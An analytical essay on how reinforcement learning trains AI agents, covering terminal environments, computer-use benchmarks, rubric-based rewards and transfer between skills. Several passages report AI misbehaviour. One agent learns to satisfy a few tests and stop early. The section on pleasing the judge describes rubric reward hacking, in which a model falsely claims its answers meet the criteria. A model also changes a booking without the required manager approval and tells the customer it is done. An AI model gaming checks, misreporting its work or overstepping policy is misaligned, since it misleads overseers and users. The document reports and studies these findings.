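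Yao and colleagues built their training recipe, River, on a similar idea. They think pretraining and SFT supply the skills, such as writing a correct search command, while RL mainly teaches when to use them. They labelled 60 skills in an agent's attempts at 589 tasks before and after RL. Skills that appeared together before RL still tended to do so afterwards (correlation 0.83), but which tasks used the same skills changed a great deal (0.27). The agent's behaviour, such as repeating itself or checking the result, predicted success fairly well, while the list of skills it used predicted success hardly better than chance. These results fit the third premise, that RL selects and arranges skills the model already has.

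River removes the faulty TMax environments and then those that GPT-5.4 failed twice in a row. About 3,500 remain, less than 30% of the collection. Compared with RL on the full set, RL on this smaller set produced gains that were on average 106% larger on one terminal benchmark and 30% larger on another, across models from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The percentages refer to the improvement in score, so a 5-point gain on the first benchmark would become about 10 points. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 5.7% to 12.5% with SFT and to 19.4% with RL.

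Yao and colleagues attribute the gain to the more reliable rewards. But discarding the tasks that GPT-5.4 failed also made the set easier, so part of the gain may come from the easier tasks suiting small models better. Yao and colleagues also took the scores for the full set from the TMax team's own report instead of repeating its runs.

Their most direct test of transfer divided the tasks into eight domains. Training on four of them did as well overall as training on all eight. Training on only two, debugging and system administration, with about 800 environments, did somewhat worse but far better than SFT alone. It also improved results on data processing and numerical work, which the agent had never practised. All of these are terminal tasks, so nearly everything an agent does in one domain, from reading error messages to running a test, carries over to the others.

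Training can also hurt performance on other tasks. When Yao and colleagues trained an agent on another, unfiltered set and gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on outside benchmarks. The agent had learned to satisfy a few tests and stop early. Starting from SFT on a wider range of tasks prevented the drop, probably because an agent that can do the work has less need for shortcuts.

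### Composing skills in the model or around it

In July 2026, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab argued that models combine known skills poorly and that the harness can do much of the combining for them. In their set-up, the Recursive Language Model, the harness lets a model split a long task into smaller calls to itself and merge the results. Each call resembles something the model has seen before, even if the whole task is unfamiliar. Hurley (2026) explains that a strategy learned on one task can then carry over to another with the same structure. According to the newsletter writer maeste, a model trained on short tasks in this harness could handle tasks 8 to 32 times as long.

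If this holds up, agency may arrive faster, because training on short tasks costs much less and gives more frequent rewards. The evidence so far is thin. Hurley reports that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the transfer with a small Qwen3 model. She then tested whether the training did harm, using tasks that the harness does not distinguish but that need different ways of merging the results. The trained model did not choose the wrong way more often than the untrained one.

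Researchers also dispute how badly models compose skills on their own. On the benchmark LongCoT, frontier models scored below 10% on chains of problems that they could solve one at a time. Zhang, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, doubts that this shows models can't reason in long chains, since they were working without such a harness. Small error rates also compound along a chain, so a model that solves 95% of single problems would complete 50 in a row only 8% of the time. In the experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues with invented string operations, RL taught a model to combine skills without any special harness.

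*Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* finds that a more elaborate harness can lower the final success rate if it divides a task too finely or steers each step too closely. Harnesses that specified only the first few steps and left the rest to the agent sometimes did better than those that specified a complete plan.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at work that the company's researchers gave to coding agents, which is less tidy than benchmark problems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and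 colleagues also found improvement in public models at the evaluator METR, which tracks the length of task that agents can finish.

If a long task were two shorter ones in a row, and success in each half were independent, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on the longer ones. The actual rate is 35%. Agents may be recovering from their mistakes, or researchers may delegate a long task only when it looks straightforward. OpenAI similarly warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone.

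Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both kinds of work are in the field where RL has had the most environments and the best automatic tests. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers told OpenAI the agents had poor research judgment and produced "AI slop", but credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to find key ideas for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

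## Using a computer: browsers and desktops

OpenAI has tried twice to train agents that use a computer as people do, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The first attempt, in 2016 and 2017, started from networks that had almost no prior knowledge, and stalled. The second started from a large pretrained model and led to a product in January 2025. Much else changed between the two attempts, but outside mathematics and code they are the closest case to a comparison of the same task with and without prior knowledge.

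### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was a platform that could turn almost any program into an RL environment. The agent saw the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back mouse movements and key presses. The first release had about a thousand environments, mostly small browser games, and about a hundred of the games had a reward. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience from one program in the next. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, told MIT Technology Review that the most important result would be general algorithms that could do this, which could also be used in robotics and language processing.

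The agents did learn some games. After an hour of training, one agent scored 17 in a sped-up version of Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. RL also worked on several racing games. Pong gives a reward for every point, so even a bad player gets frequent feedback, but a web form gives none until the agent has filled it in correctly.

OpenAI built 80 small web tasks called Mini World of Bits, ranging from clicking a certain button to answering a message in a simulated email program. On some of them, RL rarely came across a success, although imitating recorded human demonstrations could solve them. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) described in *World of Bits* a wider platform for tasks on the internet, with 17 hours of human demonstrations. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) reported in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* that imitating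 these demonstrations alone solved only 5% more tasks than random behaviour did.

Working from pixels makes the ticket program's problem much worse. If each of the ten buttons it needs measures 100 by 30 pixels on Universe's 1,024-by-768 screen, a random click hits the right button about once in 262 tries, and a sequence of ten random clicks gets every button right about once in 10^24 tries.

The agent also had to learn to read. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) used a flight-booking task with more than 14 million possible instructions and a vocabulary of over 1,700 words. Most episodes gave the agent no signal to learn from. Even if it booked one flight by luck, it would have learned little about booking the next one, because the city names meant nothing to it.

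Andrej Karpathy, who led the work on web pages at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in October 2025, in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had doubted that games would lead to general intelligence and wanted an agent that could do office work, such as accounting. He now thinks the project was "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random gets too few rewards to learn from, however much computing it uses. He thinks the network lacked useful representations of what was on the screen, and that developers had to build language models first to get them.

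### Millions of demonstrations

In 2022 Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind succeeded on an extended version of the same small web tasks without using a pretrained language model. They paid 77 people to carry out 104 tasks and recorded 2.4 million demonstrations, which averaged nine or ten seconds each and totaled about 6,300 hours. They then trained one network on all the tasks from random weights, with equal emphasis on imitating people and earning rewards.

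The network's average score matched the human average. Imitation alone and RL alone both did much worse. Researchers had already proposed combining the two in 2017, and Humphreys and colleagues concluded that the earlier work had mainly lacked data. With a thousandth of their demonstrations, about six hours' worth, the network did no better than with RL alone. Its score kept rising as they added more demonstrations, up to nearly 400 times the amount collected in 2017.

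As in Minecraft, imitation gave RL the early successes it needed, but recording demonstrations for each new piece of software would be slow. The team collected about 23,000 demonstrations per task and compared its agents after 2 billion frames of training, or about 32 years of screen time at the agent's two frames a second. The network also relied on the code that describes each page's contents, and performance fell by 75% without it.

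There was some transfer between tasks: with the same amount of practice on each task, a network trained on all 104 did much better than networks trained on one task each. But the shared network never scored on a task that involved finding and deleting a file through a terminal. Most of the human participants had needed training for that task too. Models pretrained on a lot of code now routinely work in terminals, so a broader prior probably would have helped where demonstrations of nearby tasks did not.

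### Operator and ChatGPT agent

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which combined the image understanding of GPT-4o, a general pretrained model, with reasoning trained through RL. At each step, the model receives a screenshot, reasons in words about what to do, and then clicks, scrolls or types. It repeats this until it judges the task finished or needs the user, for instance to log in.

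In OpenAI's small trials, Operator's pretrained prior carried over to many websites, but unevenly. Operator made a Spotify playlist of 1990s songs in all ten attempts but found a suitable house on a property site in only three. On a site for hiring concert halls, it succeeded eight times out of ten when the instructions explained which filters to use and gave exact times, and three times with a vaguer request. It succeeded four times out of ten with an unfamiliar text editor, which OpenAI attributed to a lack of practice with such interfaces during training.

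OpenAI did not publish how many attempts the training took or how well the model did before RL. The team behind ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator in July 2025, shared somewhat more detail in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. The team gave a model a text browser, a visual browser and a terminal on one virtual computer, set it hard tasks, and rewarded it for completing them correctly and efficiently, without telling it when to use each tool. Team member Isa Fulford said the RL data was minuscule compared with the pretraining data.

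Her colleague Casey Chu said that the model had to manage basic tasks before RL could begin, and that getting it there had taken two or perhaps three years. This fits the third premise of the argument for faster agency, but it also shows that a general model that could read and see still needed much work after pretraining before it was ready for RL on web pages.

### What eight years supplied

Operator came just over eight years after Universe. It took closer to nine and a half years from Universe for an agent to beat people on a general test of short computer tasks.

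Chu's explanation is scale. He guessed that ChatGPT agent's computer-use project, code-named "World of Bits 2", used something like 100,000 times as much computing as the original World of Bits, counting both pretraining and RL. Karpathy stresses the language model. The two accounts are compatible, since most of that computing may have gone into making the language model, but they differ on whether more RL alone would have been enough.

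Training Operator from random weights almost certainly would not have worked. In the pixel version of the ticket booking, even with 100,000 times as many random attempts, the chance of at least one success would be around one in 10^19. Frequent rewards, easier starting points or demonstrations could have helped, as they did in other domains, but each takes human work for every new task, while pretraining helps somewhat even on sites that nobody has prepared. OpenAI never trained Operator's network from random weights for comparison, so the evidence here is weaker than the evidence from Minecraft.

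In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz draws the general lesson that premature efforts stall, while capabilities tend to come quickly and with little extra work once the groundwork exists. Chu's two or three years of preparation suggest that the extra work can still be considerable, but the scores since Operator fit the lesson better.

### The scores since Operator

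OSWorld is a benchmark of tasks on a complete operating system, with ordinary programs such as browsers and office software. The best score before Operator was 22.0%. Operator's model scored 38.1%, and people scored 72.4%. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and another company's agent system at 90.2%. The best scores therefore rose from about half the human success rate to above it in a year and a half, though the comparison with people is approximate because the later scores come from a revised version of the benchmark.

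The final result doesn't show some of the mistakes models make along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used human annotations and model judges to score more than 2,800 intermediate goals in over 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Common mistakes among the models were misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the goal.

The successor benchmark is far harder. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as submitting an expense claim or filling in a visa application from scattered documents. A program checks about 27 points in each task. The strict score counts only tasks in which every check passes, while the partial score gives credit for each passed check. The table shows selected results collected by Steel.dev, which makes tools for browser agents.

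| System | Who ran the test | Strict score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | the benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its developer | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, only on tasks that need no internet | not given | 72.6% |
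| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The tests used different versions and settings, so small differences between rows mean little. Epoch AI and Steel.dev report how long people take but not how often they succeed, so these scores have no human baseline like the 72.4% on the original OSWorld.

The greater length of the tasks could explain most of the drop from one benchmark to the other. An OSWorld task takes about 30 actions and an OSWorld 2.0 task about 318. If an agent got each action right 99.5% of the time and could not correct mistakes, it would complete

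0.995^30 ≈ 86% of the short tasks and 0.995^318 ≈ 20% of the long ones,

which is close to Fable 5's score on the first and Opus 4.8's on the second. Real agents do recover from mistakes, and the two scores belong to different models, so the close match is partly luck. But it shows that a low strict score is compatible with very reliable single steps. Under the same assumptions, Fable 5.1's 41.7% needs 99.7% per action, and a strict score of 90% would need 99.97%.

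Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of realistic delays, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person takes longer than either, at 1.6 hours, but would presumably finish more of the work.

### Why identical copies matter

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why computer use had improved so much more slowly than coding, when a program can check whether an order went through as easily as whether a test passed. He argued that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run thousands of attempts in parallel from the same starting state. They can give a thousand agents their own copies of a code repository, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying out the same checkout.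 Karpathy had made much the same point the previous November, writing that an environment has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Identical states are especially important when training compares attempts with one another. Suppose sixteen copies of the ticket program try to book the last seat on the 10:10 train on a live website. All sixteen click correctly, but the first to pay gets the seat and the rest fail. GRPO would give the winner an advantage of +3.9 and each of the others −0.26, for the same clicks. This noise averages out over many groups, but it increases the number of attempts needed to identify which clicks matter.

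The history of computer use supports only part of Patel's explanation. Developers could check the Mini World of Bits tasks automatically and repeat them as often as they liked, but RL stalled on them for years. Humphreys and colleagues succeeded on an extended set of these tasks after adding demonstrations. Repeatable tasks are therefore not enough without a starting policy that sometimes succeeds.

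Reinforcement learning does not strictly require identical states. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines that visited the live internet. Some training tasks were searches for obscure facts, which leave websites unchanged. But sites went down or hit their capacity limits, and training runs sometimes failed. Learning on the live web was possible but awkward, roughly as one would expect if repeatability affects how hard progress is more than whether it happens.

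Patel himself mentions other causes of the delay. Pretraining data contains much less good visual material than text, which weakens the prior. An hour of video also takes up as much of a model's working memory as about a million tokens of text, so each attempt takes more compute. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

### Cloned applications

The usual remedy is to build a copy of the website. For the ticket program, developers would write the booking pages, fill a database with trains and seats, save this starting state, and add a script that checks the database for the right ticket afterwards. They could then start a thousand copies at once and discard each after one attempt. As early as 2016, OpenAI trained agents on cached recordings of flight-booking sites to avoid making real bookings. The WebArena benchmark uses working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. Operator's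 model scored 58.1% on it, and people scored 78.2%. According to Snorkel AI, OSWorld 2.0 has 31 self-hosted websites.

Patel says that building clones of programs like Slack and Gmail is very labour-intensive. He also says that laboratories spend billions of dollars on RL environments of all kinds, but he does not give the cost of the clones or their share of that spending.

Running the attempts is expensive too. Steel.dev lists a cost of about $2,750 for GPT-5.5 to complete one run of OSWorld 2.0, or $25 per task. At that rate, one group of 16 attempts costs about $400, and R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would cost about $135 million on tasks of this length. Developers presumably pay less to run their own models, and they can train on shorter tasks. But even with free clones, RL on long computer tasks would cost far more than RL on mathematics.

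Patel expects coding agents to take over building clones, and he thinks computer use will then improve greatly. Rebuilding an application would also be good training for the coding agent, an idea very close to the replication training that Barnett and colleagues propose. Microsoft Research and the University of North Carolina have already built "fake computers" to teach AI computer use, with tasks that even GPT-6 Astra gets wrong, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026).

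This shows that people can make hard practice tasks without real users' machines, but not that faithful clones have become cheaper. AI has probably made the pages cheaper to write, since current models build working websites from a short request. Checking a clone may now cost more than writing its pages. Even the terminal environments that Yao and colleagues reviewed, which are much simpler than a copy of Gmail, were often faulty.

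Clones can also be too uniform. The ChatGPT agent team said that picking a date from a pop-up calendar was oddly hard for their model. These calendars differ from site to site, so an agent trained on a few clones might learn only the designs in those clones. Developers could vary the clones, as OpenAI varied the simulated worlds for its robot hand.

### Has progress really been slow?

Patel's premise was reasonable when he wrote. In July 2026, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) noted that the best strict score on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6% and called larger models and more tokens a dead end. Within months, the best score rose to 32.0%, or 41.7% on Anthropic's modified version. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place to click in a screenshot, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

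The lag behind coding now looks fairly small. By the summer of 2026, models scored about as well on OSWorld as they had on SWE-bench Verified at the start of the year. On longer tasks, OpenAI's estimate of 46% for its agents on research tasks of two to four hours is not far above the best strict scores on OSWorld 2.0, where the median task is somewhat shorter. These benchmarks differ too much to estimate the gap in months, but they no longer support the claim that computer use has stalled while coding advanced.

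Some of the catching up may come from coding itself. Steelman Labs complains that agents mostly avoid the graphical interface and use a lot of computing to work around it. But an agent that edits a spreadsheet with a script is applying its programming skill to an office task, which is a form of transfer between domains, and the user gets the finished spreadsheet either way. Scripting doesn't help with programs that can only be operated by mouse, which is where Steelman Labs thinks current methods fail.

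## Professional work without an automatic checker

In law, finance, consulting, medicine and management, two good answers may have few words in common, so a program can't grade an answer by comparing it with a key. How soon agency arrives in these fields depends heavily on what else can serve as a reward. Developers mostly use a second language model, called a judge, to grade each answer against written criteria.

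### Turning criteria into a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, and an answer either meets each criterion or doesn't. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, made rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. They gave a strong language model each question with a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid). During RL, the judge marks each criterion, and the reward is

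r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. GRPO then compares 16 answers to the same question, as it would in mathematics. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose weights.

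The wording of the criteria matters. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), a report from a company that trains models for office work, gives the example of a note to a company's board. The board can already approve version 7 of a financial forecast and the general message to investors, but lawyers must still clear the exact wording and tables for outsiders. A criterion that requires the phrase "sole forecast basis" rejects two correct notes that use different words. The criterion "Provides a useful forecast update" accepts three notes that each leave out something vital. A good criterion requires the note to separate what the board can approve now from what the lawyers must still clear.

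Suppose a rubric for this task has that essential criterion and three invented ones. The important criterion is that the note gives the valuation multiples implied by the forecast, the optional one is that it fits on one page, and the pitfall is telling the board that the lawyers have already cleared the tables. The four weights add up to 2.9. If the policy writes four one-page drafts that all avoid the pitfall, GRPO scores them as follows.

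| Draft | Weights earned | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the approvals and gives the multiples | 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 | 1.00 | +1.39 |
| Separates the approvals, no multiples | 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9 | 0.76 | +0.25 |
| Gives only the multiples | 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.25 |
| Asks for approval, doesn't mention the lawyers | 0.3 + 0.9 | 0.41 | −1.39 |

The scores rank the drafts sensibly, and even the flawed drafts get different scores, so the policy can learn from a group that contains no perfect note. But the third draft earns 0.66 despite being nearly useless to the board, because it gets credit for being short and for avoiding the pitfall, both of which are easy for a note that says very little. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly gives an answer credit for every undesirable property it lacks.

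### What rubric training has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge gives a bare grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
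| RL, judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| RL, rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model that had seen a good answer wrote criteria about as useful as the physicians' own. This could make it much cheaper to bring RL to a new profession, although somebody still has to supply the good answers. Part of the measured gain may not be real, because the team used GPT-4o mini as the judge in both training and evaluation, and the policy could have learned to write what that judge scores highly. A separate experiment, tested on the hard multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond, avoids most of this problem. In that experiment, rubric training beat training on a bare grade by about 7% in relative terms.

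Judging can be cheap. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), it cost about $12 over 50 training steps. The average rubric score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. A check with a different judge was inconclusive.

Paper Instruments reports an average gain of 4.1 points on six benchmarks of office work after RL on an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash. The company is reporting on its own model, and its cost comparisons with frontier models rely on an internal test suite. Its choice of training data is more informative. It decided against using real users' requests because people leave too much unstated. If a user asks for the top ten medical technology companies, for example, a rubric that assumes they mean by revenue would penalise a correct list ranked by market value. Expert-written tasks avoid this problem but are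 slow and expensive to produce, so the company generated all its tasks with models. If such tasks are good enough, the supply of training environments for law or finance could grow with computing power and no longer be limited by experts' time.

### Learning to please the judge

Now suppose the last of the four drafts adds the sentence "This note separates what the board can approve from what needs legal clearance", but still doesn't say what needs clearance. If the judge gives credit for this sentence, the reward rises from 0.41 to 0.76, the same as for the draft that does make the distinction. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that during rubric-based RL, a model increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation. By step 600, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the policy could no longer learn anything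 from the rubric in those groups.

Researchers call this reward hacking. It can be subtle, because a policy may also learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of its answers falls, as *RubricArmor* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied how reward hacking begins by giving a judge known biases and watching for the point where the reward and real quality diverged.

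Outside such an experiment, nobody has a perfect measure of real quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family as a substitute. Every 20 training steps, this judge and the weaker one used in training grade the same answers to unfamiliar questions. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the weaker judge. To counter this, the method removes randomly chosen criteria at each step, so that the policy doesn't train on a fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faulty criteria before RL starts. Neither method helps when every available judge misses a mistake, such as a plausible but wrong reading of a contract, and RL would then make that mistake more common.

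### Checking the records instead

Some office work that looks hard to grade leaves traces that a program can check. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, simulates workplaces in retail, travel, car insurance, banking IT and consulting. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, reads the company's policies and changes records in a database. The reward is

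V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

where each c is 1 if one required condition holds at the end and 0 otherwise. A single wrong, missing or unauthorised change makes the whole reward 0, but the agent may reach the right result by any route. In 30 of the 507 test tasks, a judge also checks the final message.

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy says requires a manager's approval. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of RL on other tasks, it left the booking unchanged in all 20. A judge who read only the conversation might well have preferred the earlier behaviour.

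| Result on 507 tasks, 20 attempts each | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The planned training was only 7,200 attempts (50 steps, 18 tasks per step and 8 attempts per task), not counting groups that were replaced because every attempt had the same result. R1-Zero used more than 700 times as many. Li and colleagues had chosen 187 training tasks that the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, because rewards are most informative on such tasks. The results fit the idea that RL needs few episodes to strengthen what a model already does occasionally. They also fit sharpening, since the trained model became much more consistent but the number of tasks it solved at least once fell slightly.

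How far the gains would generalize is less clear. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026) points out that a blog post about the training described the test as outside the training distribution, while the project's code page said the test tasks were new but came from the same kinds of workflow as the training tasks. The simulated users are also unusually easy to deal with. They cooperate and stick to one goal, and Li and colleagues didn't design them to misremember facts as real customers do.

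Developers can also partly turn research into checkable tasks. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues used a model to write questions about a fixed collection of documents, including financial and scientific ones, and to produce the means of checking the answers. They then trained a small research agent to search a local copy of the collection. Its accuracy on the live web rose from 27.5% to 38.2%, compared with 35.4% after training on live searches. The local searches cost $17.52, while the live ones cost $4,548. At least for finding facts, training in a simulated environment can work as well as training in the real one and cost less.

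### Does RL on mathematics and code carry over?

If practice at mathematics and code improved professional work directly, developers would need far fewer rubrics and simulated offices. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this with one Qwen model and one set of mathematics problems. They trained one copy with RL on correct answers and others with SFT on solutions from a larger model. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with RL and fell to 21.1% or 29.0% with SFT, depending on the type of solution. On four tests of science, medicine, coding and planning, the average rose from 30.2% to 51.0% with RL. (The paper prints 60.0%, which doesn't match the four scores.)

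Much of that last gain comes from the planning test, where scores rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same model at 54.3% on that test before RL, and at 66.1% after separate RL on the same kind of mathematics. The model could evidently do most of the planning already, and the way Huan and colleagues asked the questions probably hid this. The true gain was therefore closer to 12 points than to 55.

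Cheng and colleagues also trained one of Google's Gemma models on the same problems. Some of their scores, in percent, are below.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, RL | Qwen, SFT | Gemma before | Gemma, RL | Gemma, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 | 25.2 | 48.7 | 17.4 | 21.8 | 23.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
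| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

The same RL made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effect on Gemma. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding further but lowered its tool-use score to 20.6%. Office work depends more on using tools and following instructions than on competition mathematics, so these results give little reason to expect dependable transfer to office work.

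Cheng and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL on one problem changes the choice of strategy on a new task according to

new probability ∝ old probability × (change on the training problem)^c

where c measures how similar the two tasks look to the model. Suppose mathematics training raises "work it out yourself" from 50% to 90% and lowers "use a tool" from 50% to 10%. On an office task where the model used to choose the tool 70% of the time, and with c = 0.5, that probability falls to 44%. If the task needs the tool, the model has become worse at it without losing any knowledge of how the tool works. If working it out is the right approach, the same shift helps.

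Both experiments are partly unfair to SFT, which did very badly in them. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored exactly 0% on some tests, which suggests that they ran out of space or gave answers in the wrong form. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually uses many attempts at each problem while SFT uses one solution. In their experiment, RL on mathematics raised a smaller Qwen model's average on twelve general tests from 33.8% to 43.8%, and SFT on one solution per problem did worse. SFT did as well as RL when it was given the same number of attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones. SFT on answers from a mixture of sources did better still, but most of those answers came from the RL-trained model, so this method required running RL first. The size of RL's gain is also doubtful, because three of the twelve tests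 account for about 8 of the 10 points, and on one of those three the model had scored 9.2% before RL, roughly what guessing would earn.

Other work also suggests that the training conditions matter as much as the choice between RL and SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that SFT on mathematics transferred poorly with short training, but not with longer training. But in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), which used artificial logic problems, RL transferred and SFT didn't, even though SFT scored higher on new problems of the same kind (97.3% against 90.3%). RL with rewards unrelated to correctness didn't transfer either, so in this case RL seems to have taught the model more than a better answer format.

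### Ord's worry about breadth

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord hypothesizes that because RL provides little information per token, it will keep producing great depth in the skills that developers train but less improvement in everything else. Pretraining on more text improved models at thousands of things that nobody had in mind, and users kept discovering abilities that the developers of GPT-3 and GPT-4 hadn't known about. DeepMind's early game agents show the opposite pattern. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and the program that was superhuman at Go could not play noughts and crosses. If Ord is right, we will learn less and less about a model's ability to do legal or medical work from a rising score on a coding benchmark.

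The controlled experiments count against the strongest form of this worry, that RL destroys the breadth a model already has. RL mostly did less damage than SFT, and some unrelated scores rose. But Ord's main claim is about how much new breadth RL adds, and the evidence supports that claim better. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found limited gains outside mathematics after RL on mathematics alone, and the software models that Raoof and colleagues examined gained little on other kinds of agent task. A direct test of Ord's hypothesis would need to compare RL with an increase in pretraining that uses the same amount of compute, and none of these experiments does that.

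All of them also used small models and fairly narrow training. The large laboratories are betting, much as Barnett and colleagues do, that far more varied training will produce general skills. In *T1* (2026), RL on terminal tasks also improved an agent's results on a benchmark of much longer terminal tasks. This is encouraging, but it shows transfer to longer tasks within one kind of work, not transfer from one field to another, such as from programming to law.

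### Two measures of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both designed to measure economically useful work directly, but their first results looked almost contradictory. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, with tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 complete freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. These scores are more than a year old and come from models several generations behind today's, so the gap between them is more informative than the scores themselves.

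Part of the difference comes from the tasks. GDPval tasks take an expert about seven hours on average and come with clear instructions and the necessary files. The freelance projects take about 29 hours on average, and many involve video, 3D models or architectural drawings, where language models have a weaker prior. The scoring differs too. On GDPval, a model can tie with an expert even if both of their reports need revision, but one corrupted file can make a freelance project unacceptable.

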